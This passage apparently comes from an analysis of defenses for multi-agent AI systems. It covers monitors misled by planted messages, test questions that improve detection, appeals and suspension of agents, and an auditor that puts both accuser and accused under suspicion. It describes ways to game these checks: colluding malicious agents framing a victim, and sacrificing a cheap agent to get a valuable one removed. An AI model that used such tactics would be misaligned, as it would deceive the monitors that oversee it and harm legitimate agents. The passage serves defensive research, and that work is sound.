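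Tao and colleagues found that their test questions raised accuracy from 63.4% to 83.2% in one kind of attack. The questions helped because they produced new evidence, whereas a second monitor that read the same planted messages might repeat the first one's mistake, as allies who share one radar picture do.

An appeal could serve the same purpose if a person or another system reviewed new evidence. The defender could suspend the agent during the appeal and keep its memory, so the agent could return if the appeal succeeded. This would be harder with GroupGuard, which cuts connections permanently. If a user's software keeps adding suspicious text, someone would also need to inspect the software, because resending the question would produce the same refusal.

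Penalties for false reports could discourage framing, but the defender first has to know that a report is false. In Laws and colleagues' system, an agent that receives a message can reject it and claim that the sender broke the rules. The auditor can't tell whether the sender is at fault or the receiver is lying, so it puts both under suspicion.

This exposes an agent that makes false accusations against many others. An agent that accuses three others is under suspicion three times, and each victim only once. But if it accuses the same agent three times, both are under suspicion three times. If two malicious agents each accuse the same victim once, the victim looks guiltier than either of them. Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents don't work together.

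Removing both the accuser and the accused after a disputed report would punish false accusers, but it would also let an attacker sacrifice an easily replaced agent to eliminate a valuable one. The penalty can deter attackers only if the agents they lose are hard to replace.
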